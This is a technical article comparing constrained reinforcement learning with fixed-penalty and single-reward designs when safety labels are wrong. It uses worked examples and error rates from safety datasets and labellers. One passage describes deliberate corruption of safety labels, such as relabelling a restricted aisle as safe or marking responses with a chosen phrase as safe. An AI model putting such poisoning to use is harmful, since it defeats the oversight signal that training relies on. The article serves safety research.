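# Safety as a separate constraint or as part of the reward: which holds up better when safety labels are wrong

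## What does it mean to give safety its own constraint?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step, the system observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a numerical score called the reward. Training adjusts the policy, the learned rule that chooses actions, to increase the total reward. The method suits tasks where people can score behaviour more easily than they can specify the best behaviour in advance, such as moving a robot across a cluttered room or answering questions with a language model.

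Safe reinforcement learning trains systems to do a task while avoiding harm. Designers can measure harm as a separate number, called the cost, and require its average to stay under a limit. Or they can include harm in the reward, so that training maximises a single number. Both methods depend on labels that mark which behaviour is harmful, and these labels are sometimes wrong. Which method loses more safety when that happens depends on how each one turns labels into behaviour, which this section explains.

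### The constrained problem and its multiplier

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function. The constrained version, whose standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, adds a cost function and a cost limit $d$. Write $J_R$ for the total reward a policy $\pi$ earns in an average episode and $J_C$ for the total cost it runs up. The problem is then

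$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

In Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI, the cost is 1 at every step where the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone, and 0 otherwise (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). A limit of 25 allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, so a policy with 50 unsafe steps in half its episodes and none in the rest would pass. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, reviews seven common formulations, some of them stricter, such as one in which the total cost must stay under the threshold with probability 1. The survey attributes the average form's popularity to its algebra. Averages add up, so a weighted sum of reward and cost is itself an ordinary reward, and the theory and algorithms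 for ordinary rewards still apply.

The Lagrangian exploits this. It combines the two quantities into one expression,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost, in units of reward. The constrained problem amounts to maximising over policies the smallest value that $L$ can take over $\lambda$. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough $\lambda$ drags $L$ down without bound. If a policy respects the limit, the smallest value comes at $\lambda = 0$ and equals $J_R$. So only policies within the limit can win, and among them the one with the most reward does.

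A primal-dual method looks for that solution by alternation. The policy takes a step that raises $L$, and then $\lambda$ takes a step of its own, the dual update:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size, and the maximum with zero keeps the penalty weight from becoming negative, which would reward harm. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces the alternating updates to work from 1958. The method has hardly changed since, and *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it in the same form.

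Suppose $\lambda = 0.50$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $d = 25$, and the latest batch of episodes has an average cost of 40. The excess is 15, so $\lambda$ rises to $0.50 + 0.01 \times 15 = 0.65$. This changes whether training favors a shortcut that gains the robot 0.6 of reward but involves one unsafe step. When $\lambda$ was 0.50, the shortcut had a net value of $0.6 - 0.50 = 0.10$, so training encouraged it. With $\lambda$ at 0.65, its net value is $-0.05$, so training discourages it. If the next batch averages a cost of 20, $\lambda$ drops by 0.05 to 0.60 and the shortcut breaks even. The multiplier can keep oscillating like this for a long time. The $J_C$ in the update is measured cost, so a harmful step labeled "safe" adds nothing to it.

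### Two designs without a limit

The fixed-penalty design maximises $J_R - wJ_C$, with a weight $w$ that the designer fixes before training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that this is the multiplier method with the dual step size set to zero. The problem no longer includes a limit on cost, so the policy's final cost is whatever results from the choice of $w$.

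OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019) uses a self-driving car to show the difference between making safety part of the reward and giving it a separate constraint. The car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the fare is high enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy. In the constrained design, the developer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it.

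A single learned reward does away with the explicit weight as well. People compare pairs of outputs and choose the one they prefer overall, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy maximises the model's score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common way of fine-tuning language models, usually takes this form. The annotators decide how much harm to tolerate for how much help, one comparison at a time, and no setting anywhere records the exchange rate they used. (Safe RLHF, a constrained method for language models, trains a separate cost model instead.)

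### Three places to keep safety apart

"Separate" can refer to the labels, to the networks that learn from them, or to the objective. Labels are separate when annotators or sensors record harm apart from task success. Networks are separate when one of them learns only from the harm labels, such as a cost model that scores responses or a cost critic that predicts future cost and guides the policy updates. The objective is separate when cost has its own limit.

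A system can keep safety separate from reward at some levels and merge them at others. Suppose a robot has a collision sensor that labels cost separately from reward. If the programmer subtracts the cost, multiplied by a fixed weight $w$, from the reward before training, a single critic learns the combined signal. The programmer could instead train separate reward and cost critics and combine their predictions using the same weight. The networks would then be separate, but there would still be no limit on cost.

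A constraint doesn't require a cost network either. The dual update needs an estimate of average cost, which can come from adding up the costs in recent episodes. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes the common approach as ordinary training on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, with $\lambda$ updated in parallel. Two constrained systems can therefore use quite different components to process the same bad labels. If an experiment changes the networks and the objective at the same time, we can't tell which change made the difference. The single learned reward merges safety into the task at all three levels.

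### The same optimum by different routes

With correct labels, the constrained and fixed-penalty designs are more similar than they look. Suppose a robot has two routes to its goal. The fast route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 40, the slow route has a reward of 4 and a cost of 10, and the limit on average cost is 25. The robot earns the most reward within the limit by picking a route at random before each episode, with equal probability, which gives an average reward of 7 and an average cost of 25.

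If we drop the limit and instead subtract $\lambda = 0.2$ per unit of cost from the reward, the fast route scores $10 - 0.2 \times 40 = 2$ and the slow route scores $4 - 0.2 \times 10 = 2$. Adding back the constant $\lambda d = 0.2 \times 25 = 5$ gives 7, the constrained optimum. Other values of $\lambda$ give a higher result. At both 0.1 and 0.3, for example, the maximum of the Lagrangian is 8.5. Each nonnegative $\lambda$ gives an upper bound on the constrained optimum. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and the constrained optimum, and in this example it is zero.

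Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that this holds for constrained reinforcement learning in general. The result isn't obvious, because the problem is not convex in the policy, and non-convex problems often have a gap. The proof uses the fact that, for any two policies, there is a third whose average reward and average cost lie between theirs in any chosen proportion, as with the coin toss between the two routes. The return-cost frontier, the curve of the best reward obtainable at each level of cost, therefore has no dents, so a straight line can touch it at any point without crossing it. The slope of that line is the right penalty weight, $\lambda^*$. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the slope to measure how restrictive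 a limit is. Where the frontier is steep, tightening the limit slightly greatly reduces the best obtainable reward.

The theorem requires that rewards and costs be bounded and that some policy have a cost strictly below the limit, which is Slater's condition. The distance below the limit is the Slater margin $\rho$. The slow route has a cost of 10 against a limit of 25, which gives a margin of 15. For neural-network policies, Paternain and colleagues bound the gap by a quantity proportional to the network's approximation error, so a flexible enough network nearly closes it. The result also assumes fixed dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a case in which a gap appears when the transition probabilities are uncertain and the policy is optimized for the worst case. The gap disappears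 when the uncertainty is removed.

Both designs therefore trace the same frontier of trade-offs, but they differ in how training arrives at the weight. Setting it by hand is slow. To map the frontiers, Spoor and colleagues trained policies at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks, and they found that the best value depended heavily on the task. Label errors in the constrained design also enter the dual update and move $\lambda$ itself, whereas in the fixed-penalty design they change only the cost that the fixed weight $w$ multiplies.

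This equivalence in value does not guarantee the same policy. With a penalty of 0.2 per unit of cost, the fast route, the slow route and every mixture of them score 2, so an algorithm that maximises the score may return any of them, including the fast route, which has a cost of 40. At 0.19 the fast route scores highest, and at 0.21 the slow route does. No fixed penalty singles out the coin toss. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the general reason, which is that an unconstrained problem always has an optimal policy that never randomises, while a constrained one may not.

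In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in a simple monitoring task. An agent must spend at least one third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as it can at another location. If the two requirements are instead added to the reward, each with its own weight, every policy earns the same weighted reward when both weights equal 1. At other settings, the policies that maximise the weighted reward break a requirement.

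Updating the multiplier during training does not fully solve this. In the monitoring task, the dual update makes the agent switch between policies that meet the requirements only on average over time, not individually. Someone who stops training and keeps the last policy may therefore keep a bad one. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* cites the zero duality gap as a guarantee that training converges to the optimal policy, which is too strong because the theorem concerns the optimal value.

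Ramirez and colleagues criticise fixed penalties more broadly. In non-convex problems, the frontier can have dents, and then no penalty weight makes the constrained solution optimal, even as a tie. In their example, the goal is to minimise $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ under a limit, and every penalty weight puts the solution at one end of the interval or the other. Reinforcement learning over all possible policies avoids this problem because mixing policies fills the dents. A network that can't represent those mixtures may still have this problem.

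### The case for a limit and the case for one number

Ray and colleagues argued for making constraints the standard formalism for safe exploration, mainly because a designer can often state an acceptable accident rate but finds it much harder to say how much task reward to subtract for each accident. Nobody can work out which penalty will produce a given accident rate without running the training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

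Ramirez and colleagues measured this difficulty in a classification task with a 70% target for one average prediction. They tried the same 20 values, spanning six orders of magnitude, first as penalty weights and then as dual step sizes. Fifteen of the step sizes met the target, but none of the weights did. They acknowledge that a finer sweep might have found a workable weight, but a designer would have to do that extra work.

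Ray and colleagues also argue that safety saturates, meaning that past some point, reducing cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. A limit marks that point, whereas a fixed penalty keeps trading away reward to reduce harm further. The limit is an advantage when the cost is right, but less clearly so when labels miss harm, because training pushes less to reduce cost once *measured* cost is under the limit, whatever the true cost is.

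Somebody still has to get the cost function right, so one objection to constraints is that they only move the problem of specifying good behaviour. Ray and colleagues respond that developers can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn rewards, and that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" carries over from one task to the next better than a reward for assembling widgets. They also conjecture that constraints may make agents meet safety requirements more robustly. Results on the standard Safety Gym tasks can't confirm or refute this, because the simulator computes each cost from events it generates, so the labels are correct by construction.

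The main argument for combining safety and reward into one number is that less can go wrong, and Ramirez and colleagues present it fairly even though they favour constraints. A fixed penalty gives a single loss that fits ordinary training pipelines, with no multiplier to update or damp, and moderate tuning often produces acceptable results. A constrained method has to estimate its violations from small batches of data, and noise in those estimates carries over into the multiplier. The multiplier adds little computing time, about 5% in one of their two timing tests and under 2% in the other. They also accept that a penalty suits anything people would merely like less of, where a hard limit would separate acceptable from unacceptable more sharply than the problem warrants.

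Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal can capture everything people mean by goals. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* reads it partly as advice to concentrate on single-objective problems because research will progress faster there. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out to specify the conditions under which the hypothesis is true. The two-route example shows why it needs conditions, since no assignment of a single reward to each route makes a fair coin toss the only best policy.

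### Measuring fragility

A comparison under bad labels needs a yardstick. Let $J$ be the true harm rate, meaning how often the policy causes harm by correct labels, as opposed to the measured $J_C$. Let $e$ be the amount of label error. The fragility of a design is the change in true harm, and the reward lost, per unit of label error:

$$F_{\text{harm}} = \frac{\Delta J}{\Delta e}, \qquad F_{\text{reward}} = -\frac{\Delta J_R}{\Delta e}.$$

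If labellers start to miss 10% of harmful steps and the true number of unsafe steps per episode rises from 25 to 28, the fragility in harm is 0.3 unsafe steps per episode for each percentage point of missed labels. We need to measure reward as well as harm, because a robot that never moves causes no harm however bad the labels are, but it also earns no reward.

For the constrained and fixed-penalty designs, $e$ is either the missed-harm rate $\alpha$, the share of harmful cases labeled "safe", or the false-alarm rate $\beta$, the share of safe cases labeled "harmful". The two rates should be kept separate because missed harms make a policy look safer than it is and false alarms make it look more dangerous, so they could cancel in a combined figure. A single learned reward has no separate harm labels, so its $e$ is the share of comparisons in which a mistake about harm ranked the wrong response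 first. The designs should also start with settings that give the same true harm on clean labels. Otherwise an overcautious penalty weight would be mistaken for robustness.

Paternain and colleagues' perturbation function gives a first estimate of how much reward the constrained design loses when labels are wrong. The function gives the best obtainable reward as the limit shifts, and its slope is $\lambda^*$. Suppose false alarms add one unit to the measured cost of every policy. The limit of 25 then acts as a limit of 24 on true cost, so the robot with two routes must take the slow one slightly more often, and its average reward falls from 7 to 6.8. This loss of 0.2 equals $\lambda^*$, so the same labelling mistake reduces reward more on tasks where the frontier is steeper.

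## How often are safety labels wrong, and in which direction?

Outside a simulator, someone or something has to detect harm before it can be labelled. Robots depend on sensors, and language models depend on crowdworkers or other language models to mark responses "safe" or "unsafe". These labellers make several kinds of mistake, some of which raise the measured cost and some of which lower it.

### Kinds of label error

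Some wrong labels mark harm as safe. For example, a contact sensor that registers only hard impacts will record no harm when a robot arm brushes against someone. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HarmBench, a collection of attacks on chatbots, in which a chatbot's convincing bomb threat was labelled "safe". Software can produce the same error in bulk. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a contract-checking system whose code searched the metadata of each reviewer's feedback for a particular string. If the string was absent, the code recorded the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer had written that the clause broke the rules.

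Other wrong labels are false alarms. A depth camera may register a reflection as an obstacle, so the robot is penalized for a collision that never happened. In BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with safety labels, Suleymanov and colleagues found a description of foxglove labeled "unsafe". The description mentioned the plant's use for heart conditions and warned that it can be toxic.

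Some safety labels are quantities, such as the force of a contact, and a sensor may read them too high as often as too low. Averaging many readings removes most of this zero-mean noise. People's ratings can be just as unsteady. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Yes/no labels can't have zero-mean noise on a single case, and over many cases their errors cancel only if missed harms and false alarms are equally common.

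Errors can also concentrate in certain cases. A laser scanner whose beam passes through glass may be right almost everywhere and wrong at every glass door. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, had a language model fill in a fixed form about each of 200 prompts, so that written rules could turn the answers into labels. The model's output was unusable for eight prompts, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm. Their method gives no label in such cases, so an overall failure rate of 4% can leave much of the data on one kind of harm unlabeled.

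Someone who corrupts labels deliberately chooses which ones to change. A person with access to a warehouse robot's logs could relabel every entry into one restricted aisle as safe, and a dishonest annotator could mark as safe every response that contains a certain phrase. A few such labels can do more damage than many random ones, because they all push training in the same direction. Ordinary measures of agreement between annotators don't show how common deliberate corruption is.

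### Disagreement is not an error rate

For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired more than 70 crowdworkers to judge answers from a small language model. A worker could mark an answer "safe" only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. In the larger release of the dataset, answers have an average of 3.34 labels each, from different workers, who agreed with one another 81.68% of the time. About 55% of the labels are "unsafe", so workers who labelled at random in that proportion would have agreed about 51% of the time.

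To turn agreement into an error rate, we have to make assumptions. Suppose every worker errs independently with probability $e$, equally often on harmful and safe answers. Two workers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.8168,$$

which gives $e \approx 0.10$. A majority vote of three such workers would be wrong only about 3% of the time.

Real workers aren't independent, though. They follow the same guidelines, and an answer that sounds harmless can mislead all of them, so a label can be wrong even when everyone agrees on it. Automated labellers can also be consistent but biased. Lyu and Rahmani cite a study of two AI judges in commercial use that had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but were strongly influenced by the order in which responses appeared. Conversely, two workers may disagree about a political joke without either misreading it, because they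 have different standards for what is unsafe.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistent individual raters were in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts that differed only in wording, the scores were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. The less consistent half of the raters also scored prompts about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

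If the consistent raters are right, the original labels err towards missing harm. But a rater who gives every prompt the maximum score of 100 is also perfectly consistent, which may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model. Their raters also judged prompts, whereas a cost model needs labels for responses.

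### Wrong labels and misread labels

Audits come closer to measuring an error rate because someone rechecks each doubtful label. Suleymanov and colleagues built a system that checks responses against written safety policies, and three people reviewed cases where its result differed from a dataset's label. They changed a label only if all three agreed with the system's result, which happened for 14.67% of the sampled responses from BeaverTails and 14.44% of those from ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

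Many of those changes reflect a different policy rather than a mistake. Some ToxicChat entries, for example, have no response, so a label may be correct about the user's message even though there is no response to cause harm. The reviewers would also have missed any error that the system shared with the original labels, and reading the system's arguments may have made them more likely to agree with it. Errors went both ways, and across all eight benchmarks the number of responses labeled "unsafe" fell only from 817 to 799 out of 1,785.

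Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, report figures that look much worse. They studied PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, two datasets in which annotators compared pairs of responses and chose one. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled each response. It marked 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe. The researchers kept only the pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. Subtraction gives the other combinations:

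| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only the last row contains reversals. In most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, both responses are harmful and the annotator correctly picked the safer one, which is still harmful. In HH-RLHF, "rejected" often means less helpful. One annotator, for instance, rejected a polite refusal in favor of a reply that offered to help find a senator's home address.

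Reversals are rare overall, but they matter more in pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, because these pairs can teach a model to prefer safety. About 2% of these pairs are reversed in PKU-SafeRLHF and about 18% in HH-RLHF. These percentages are rough, because the judge disagreed with human annotators on 7% of a separate sample. A reversal may not be a mistake if the annotator was thinking mainly of helpfulness, but a single reward model trained on the comparison still learns to favour the harmful response.

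Kumar and colleagues overstate the problem when they call the PKU-SafeRLHF labels "effectively inverted". The dataset also has a safe/unsafe label for each response (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024, *PKU-SafeRLHF*), so a cost model trained on those labels can learn that both responses in a pair are harmful. The problem arises when a training method takes "chosen" to mean "safe".

The same distinction matters when a system learns control from recorded behaviour. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses data with both safety labels and preferences between segments of behaviour, and a preferred segment can be unsafe. When the researchers removed pairs with an unsafe preferred segment, their method performed much worse and failed to learn safe behaviour. The removed pairs had contained useful information about reward.

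Coarse safe/unsafe labels can also be quite reliable after careful filtering. For *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' action records, five reviewers checked every label before release. They changed 5 safe/unsafe labels and 165 labels describing the source of the risk, the type of failure or the resulting harm.

### Missed harm or false alarms?

When the AI judge that Kumar and colleagues used made errors, it almost always missed harm. It disagreed with human annotators on 14 of 200 responses, and in 13 of those cases the humans labelled the response unsafe and the judge labelled it safe. Other automated labellers vary widely. In 2024, Ji and colleagues tested several against the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, and Suleymanov and colleagues tested newer ones on responses to attacks, using the majority vote of three people as the reference.

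| Labeller | Tested by | Missed-harm rate (α) | False-alarm rate (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | Ji and colleagues | 95% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard | Ji and colleagues | 41% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Ji and colleagues | 13% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Suleymanov and colleagues | 21% | 17% |
| WildGuard | Suleymanov and colleagues | 6% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | Suleymanov and colleagues | 10% | 7% |

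Most of these labellers have a higher missed-harm rate than false-alarm rate, but WildGuard has a higher false-alarm rate. The two tests used different responses and definitions of harm, so their rates aren't comparable.

Whether measured harm is too low or too high also depends on how many responses are harmful, because α applies to harmful responses and β to safe ones. Suppose Llama Guard 2 labels 1,000 responses, of which 500 are harmful. It misses 65 of them and wrongly flags about 54 safe ones, so it counts 489 harmful responses, slightly too few. Now suppose training reduces the true number to 25, roughly the improvement that Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) report in *Safe RLHF*. The labeller misses about 3 of these and wrongly flags about 104 safe responses, so it counts 126, about five times the true number. The same labeller can therefore understate harm early in training and greatly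 overstate it later. This assumes that α and β stay fixed, but the policy may drift towards kinds of harm that the labeller can't detect, which would raise α.

### Does asking about safety separately give cleaner labels?

One argument for separate constraints is that people label harm more reliably when they don't have to weigh it against helpfulness. Dai and colleagues tested this with responses from their first round of training. Crowdworkers who judged the two qualities separately agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. When workers gave a single overall preference instead, they agreed 61.65% of the time. Researchers inspected 10% of the work and approved at least 90% of the separate judgements they checked, but less than 80% of the overall ones.

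Both results support separate questions, but the gain in agreement is modest. Under the same assumption of independent, equally likely errors, 61.65% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 26% per worker, and 66.53% to about 21%.

The lower agreement on overall preferences may not come from mistakes about harm. Two workers can agree about which response is more harmful and which is more helpful, but disagree about whether the extra help justifies the extra harm. The researchers' approval is also an ambiguous measure of labelling mistakes, since they may have weighed helpfulness against harm differently from the crowdworkers. These differences still give a single reward model contradictory examples.

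BeaverTails also suggests that asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately doesn't guarantee reliable rankings. Its workers agreed on only 62.39% of helpfulness rankings and 60.91% of harmlessness rankings, about the same rate as the Safe RLHF workers who gave one overall preference. Agreement was this low even though the workers could see a safety label for each response and had to rank safe responses above harmful ones. The two projects used different data, so this isn't a controlled comparison. BeaverTails workers agreed more often on the yes/no safety label, but that may be due as much to the list of 14 harm categories, or to the ease of judging one response at a time, as to separating safety from helpfulness.

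Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on their separate safety labels and rankings. Its accuracy at classifying held-out responses as safe or unsafe fell from 95.62% in the first round to 84.54% in the second, and was 85.88% in the third. Worse labels could explain the drop, but so could harder cases. From the second round, they added prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, and the model writing the responses had already had safety training, so its remaining failures were probably less obvious. The cost model's accuracy at ranking responses by harm stayed between 74% and 76%, which makes a general decline in label quality less likely. Accuracy here means agreement with the crowdworkers, so a cost model that copied their shared mistakes would score well.

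Accuracy also doesn't show whether the errors are mostly missed harms or false alarms. If 150 of 1,000 responses are harmful, a cost model that calls everything safe is 85% accurate, with a missed-harm rate of 100%. A model that catches every harmful response but wrongly flags 150 safe ones is also 85% accurate, with a false-alarm rate of about 18%. In a constrained design, the first model would never detect a violation of the limit, while the second could make the policy refuse harmless requests.

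## Where does training settle when the labels are wrong?

Suppose a share $J$ of a language model's responses are truly harmful. Labellers flag a fraction $1-\alpha$ of these and a fraction $\beta$ of the safe ones, so the measured harm rate is

$$J_C = (1-\alpha)J + \beta(1-J) = \beta + (1-\alpha-\beta)J.$$

False alarms add a constant $\beta$ to the measurement, and both kinds of error shrink the part that depends on true harm.

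In the constrained design, training keeps $J_C$ at or below $d$. As long as $1-\alpha-\beta$ is positive, that is the same as requiring

$$J \le \frac{d-\beta}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

So the policy still obeys a limit on true harm, but a shifted one. Missed harms loosen it and false alarms tighten it.

For the fixed-penalty design, write $R(J)$ for the best return obtainable at true harm rate $J$. Training maximises

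$$R(J) - wJ_C = R(J) - w(1-\alpha-\beta)J - w\beta.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which policy scores highest. Dropping it leaves the original problem with a smaller weight, $w(1-\alpha-\beta)$. Both kinds of error reduce this weight, so false alarms make a penalised policy slightly more harmful, while they make a constrained policy safer.

### A worked example

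In an invented example, the best return at true harm rate $J$ is $\sqrt{J}$. The designer will accept harm in 4% of responses, so the limit is $d = 0.04$. The slope of $\sqrt{J}$ there is $1/(2\sqrt{0.04}) = 2.5$, so a penalty weight of $w = 2.5$ gives the same policy as the limit when the labels are right. At an effective weight of $v$, the best policy has $J = 1/(4v^2)$.

| Label errors | Constrained: true harm | Constrained: return | Penalised: true harm | Penalised: return |
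|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| α = 0.4, β = 0 | 0.067 | 0.258 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| α = 0, β = 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.143 | 0.042 | 0.204 |
| α = 0, β = 0.05 | No solution | No solution | 0.044 | 0.211 |

When labellers miss 40% of harms, the constrained policy's true harm rises to $0.04/0.6 = 0.067$. The penalty weight shrinks to 1.5, and the penalised policy's true harm rises to 0.111, nearly three times the intended rate. With 2% false alarms, the constrained policy halves its true harm but loses more than a quarter of its return, while the penalised policy barely changes.

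In the last row, even a policy that never does harm has a measured rate of 0.05, which is over the limit, so every dual update raises $\lambda$ and it grows without bound. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) gives the corresponding formal result, that an unbounded dual problem implies that no policy satisfies the constraint. On the $\sqrt{J}$ frontier, a growing $\lambda$ pushes both harm and return towards zero. Training may be less stable with a neural network. In an experiment in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the multiplier on an unsatisfied constraint kept growing until the critic's loss diverged and performance collapsed. The constraint there went unsatisfied because the agent needed a long time to find behaviour that met it, not because the labels were wrong, but the dual update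 works the same way in both cases.

When harm is rare, the limit is far more sensitive to false alarms than to missed harms. Near $d = 0.04$, one percentage point of false alarms lowers the permitted true harm by about 0.96 points, while one percentage point of missed harms raises it by 0.04 points. A false-alarm rate of 1.7% therefore cancels the effect of a 40% missed-harm rate.

Of the six automated labellers that Ji and colleagues and Suleymanov and colleagues tested, five had false-alarm rates of 6% or more. At those rates, a policy could meet a 4% limit on flagged responses only by sticking to responses that the labeller seldom flags, such as refusals. The sixth, OpenAI's Moderation API, had a false-alarm rate of 0.2% but missed 95% of harms. With that labeller, a 4% limit would permit a true harm rate of 79%. The penalised design would do no better, because on the $\sqrt{J}$ frontier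 the shrunken weight would be too small to deter any harm.

### The ranking depends on the frontier

The constrained design was safer under missed harms in this example, but only because of the choice of $\sqrt{J}$. Here is the same case, with $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0$, on three frontiers. The weight $w$ is again set to match the 4% limit on clean labels.

| Best return | Weight w | λ after training | Constrained: true harm | Penalised: true harm |
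|---|---|---|---|---|
| √J | 2.5 | 3.23 | 0.067 | 0.111 |
| ln J | 25 | 25 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| −1/J | 625 | 375 | 0.067 | 0.052 |

The constrained result is the same each time because the shifted limit doesn't depend on the frontier. The penalised result does depend on it. Suppose the frontier's slope falls by $k$% when harm rises by 1%. Then missed harms move the penalised policy to

$$J = \frac{d}{(1-\alpha)^{1/k}},$$

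compared with $d/(1-\alpha)$ for the constrained one. The value of $k$ is ½ for $\sqrt{J}$, 1 for $\ln J$ and 2 for $-1/J$, so the constraint is safer when $k$ is below 1 and the penalty is safer when it is above 1.

The difference comes from how much reward the policy can still gain from extra harm. On the $\sqrt{J}$ frontier it can still gain a lot, so weakening the penalty leads to much more harm. On the $-1/J$ frontier the gains shrink quickly, so weakening the penalty makes little difference. The constrained policy uses all of its loosened allowance, however small the gain. The multiplier follows the same pattern, rising to make up for some of the missed harms on the first frontier, staying the same on the second, and falling on the third.

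False alarms don't produce this reversal. They always tighten the limit and weaken the penalty, so the constrained policy ends up with less harm and less reward on any of these frontiers. We can learn the shape of a real task's frontier only by measuring it, as Spoor and colleagues did for simulated robots.

When the frontier has corners instead of a smooth curve, label errors can have no effect on a penalised design up to some point and then make it fail all at once. The robot from the earlier example has a fast route (reward 10, cost 40) and a slow one (reward 4, cost 10). With correct labels, either a limit of 10 or a weight of 0.3 keeps it on the slow route. If the sensors miss 20% of unsafe steps, the effective weight falls to 0.24. That is still above 0.2, where the two routes tie, so the penalised robot stays on the slow route. The constrained robot's limit loosens to 12.5, and it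 takes the fast route about one time in twelve. At 40% missed, the effective weight drops to 0.18 and the penalised robot takes the fast route every time, for a cost of 40. The constrained robot's average cost is 16.7.

The jump is larger when the frontier has dents. In the cosine example from Ramirez and colleagues, the goal is to minimise $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ low. Any weight above 1 gives $\sin x = 0$, and any weight below 1 gives $\sin x = 1$, the largest violation possible. If the labels miss 40% of the cost, a weight of 1.5 acts like 0.9, so $\sin x$ jumps from 0 to 1. With the same labels, a limit of 0.1 on $\sin x$ would let it reach about 0.17.

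### Evidence for the two effects

Research on classifiers has also found the shifted limit. In *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers that must keep the more serious kind of mistake under a limit, such as telling no more than 5% of ill patients that they are healthy. In one of their examples, 15% of the cases labelled as the serious class really belong to the other one. In medical terms, 15% of the people labelled "ill" are healthy. When a classifier correctly calls them healthy, each one counts as a missed illness toward the 5% limit. A cut-off that misses 5% of the labelled cases therefore misses only about 0.6% of the real ones, and the share of healthy people it calls ill rises from 36% to 70%. As in the false-alarm row of the worked example, the classifier becomes safer than required and much less useful.

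Errors can loosen a limit as well. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, looked at classifiers that must treat two groups similarly, where the records of who belongs to which group contain mistakes. They proved that a limit $\tau$ on the true difference between the groups corresponds to a limit of $\tau(1-\alpha-\beta)$ on the measured difference, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the proportions in which the recorded groups mix. If the two add up to 0.4, a classifier that just meets a measured limit of 0.03 has a true difference of 0.05. There is no added $\beta$ here because the constraint is on a difference between groups. A harm rate is not a difference, which is why a safety limit can become impossible to meet and this one can't. (Inverting the formula to correct the limit is one of the protections available to designers.)

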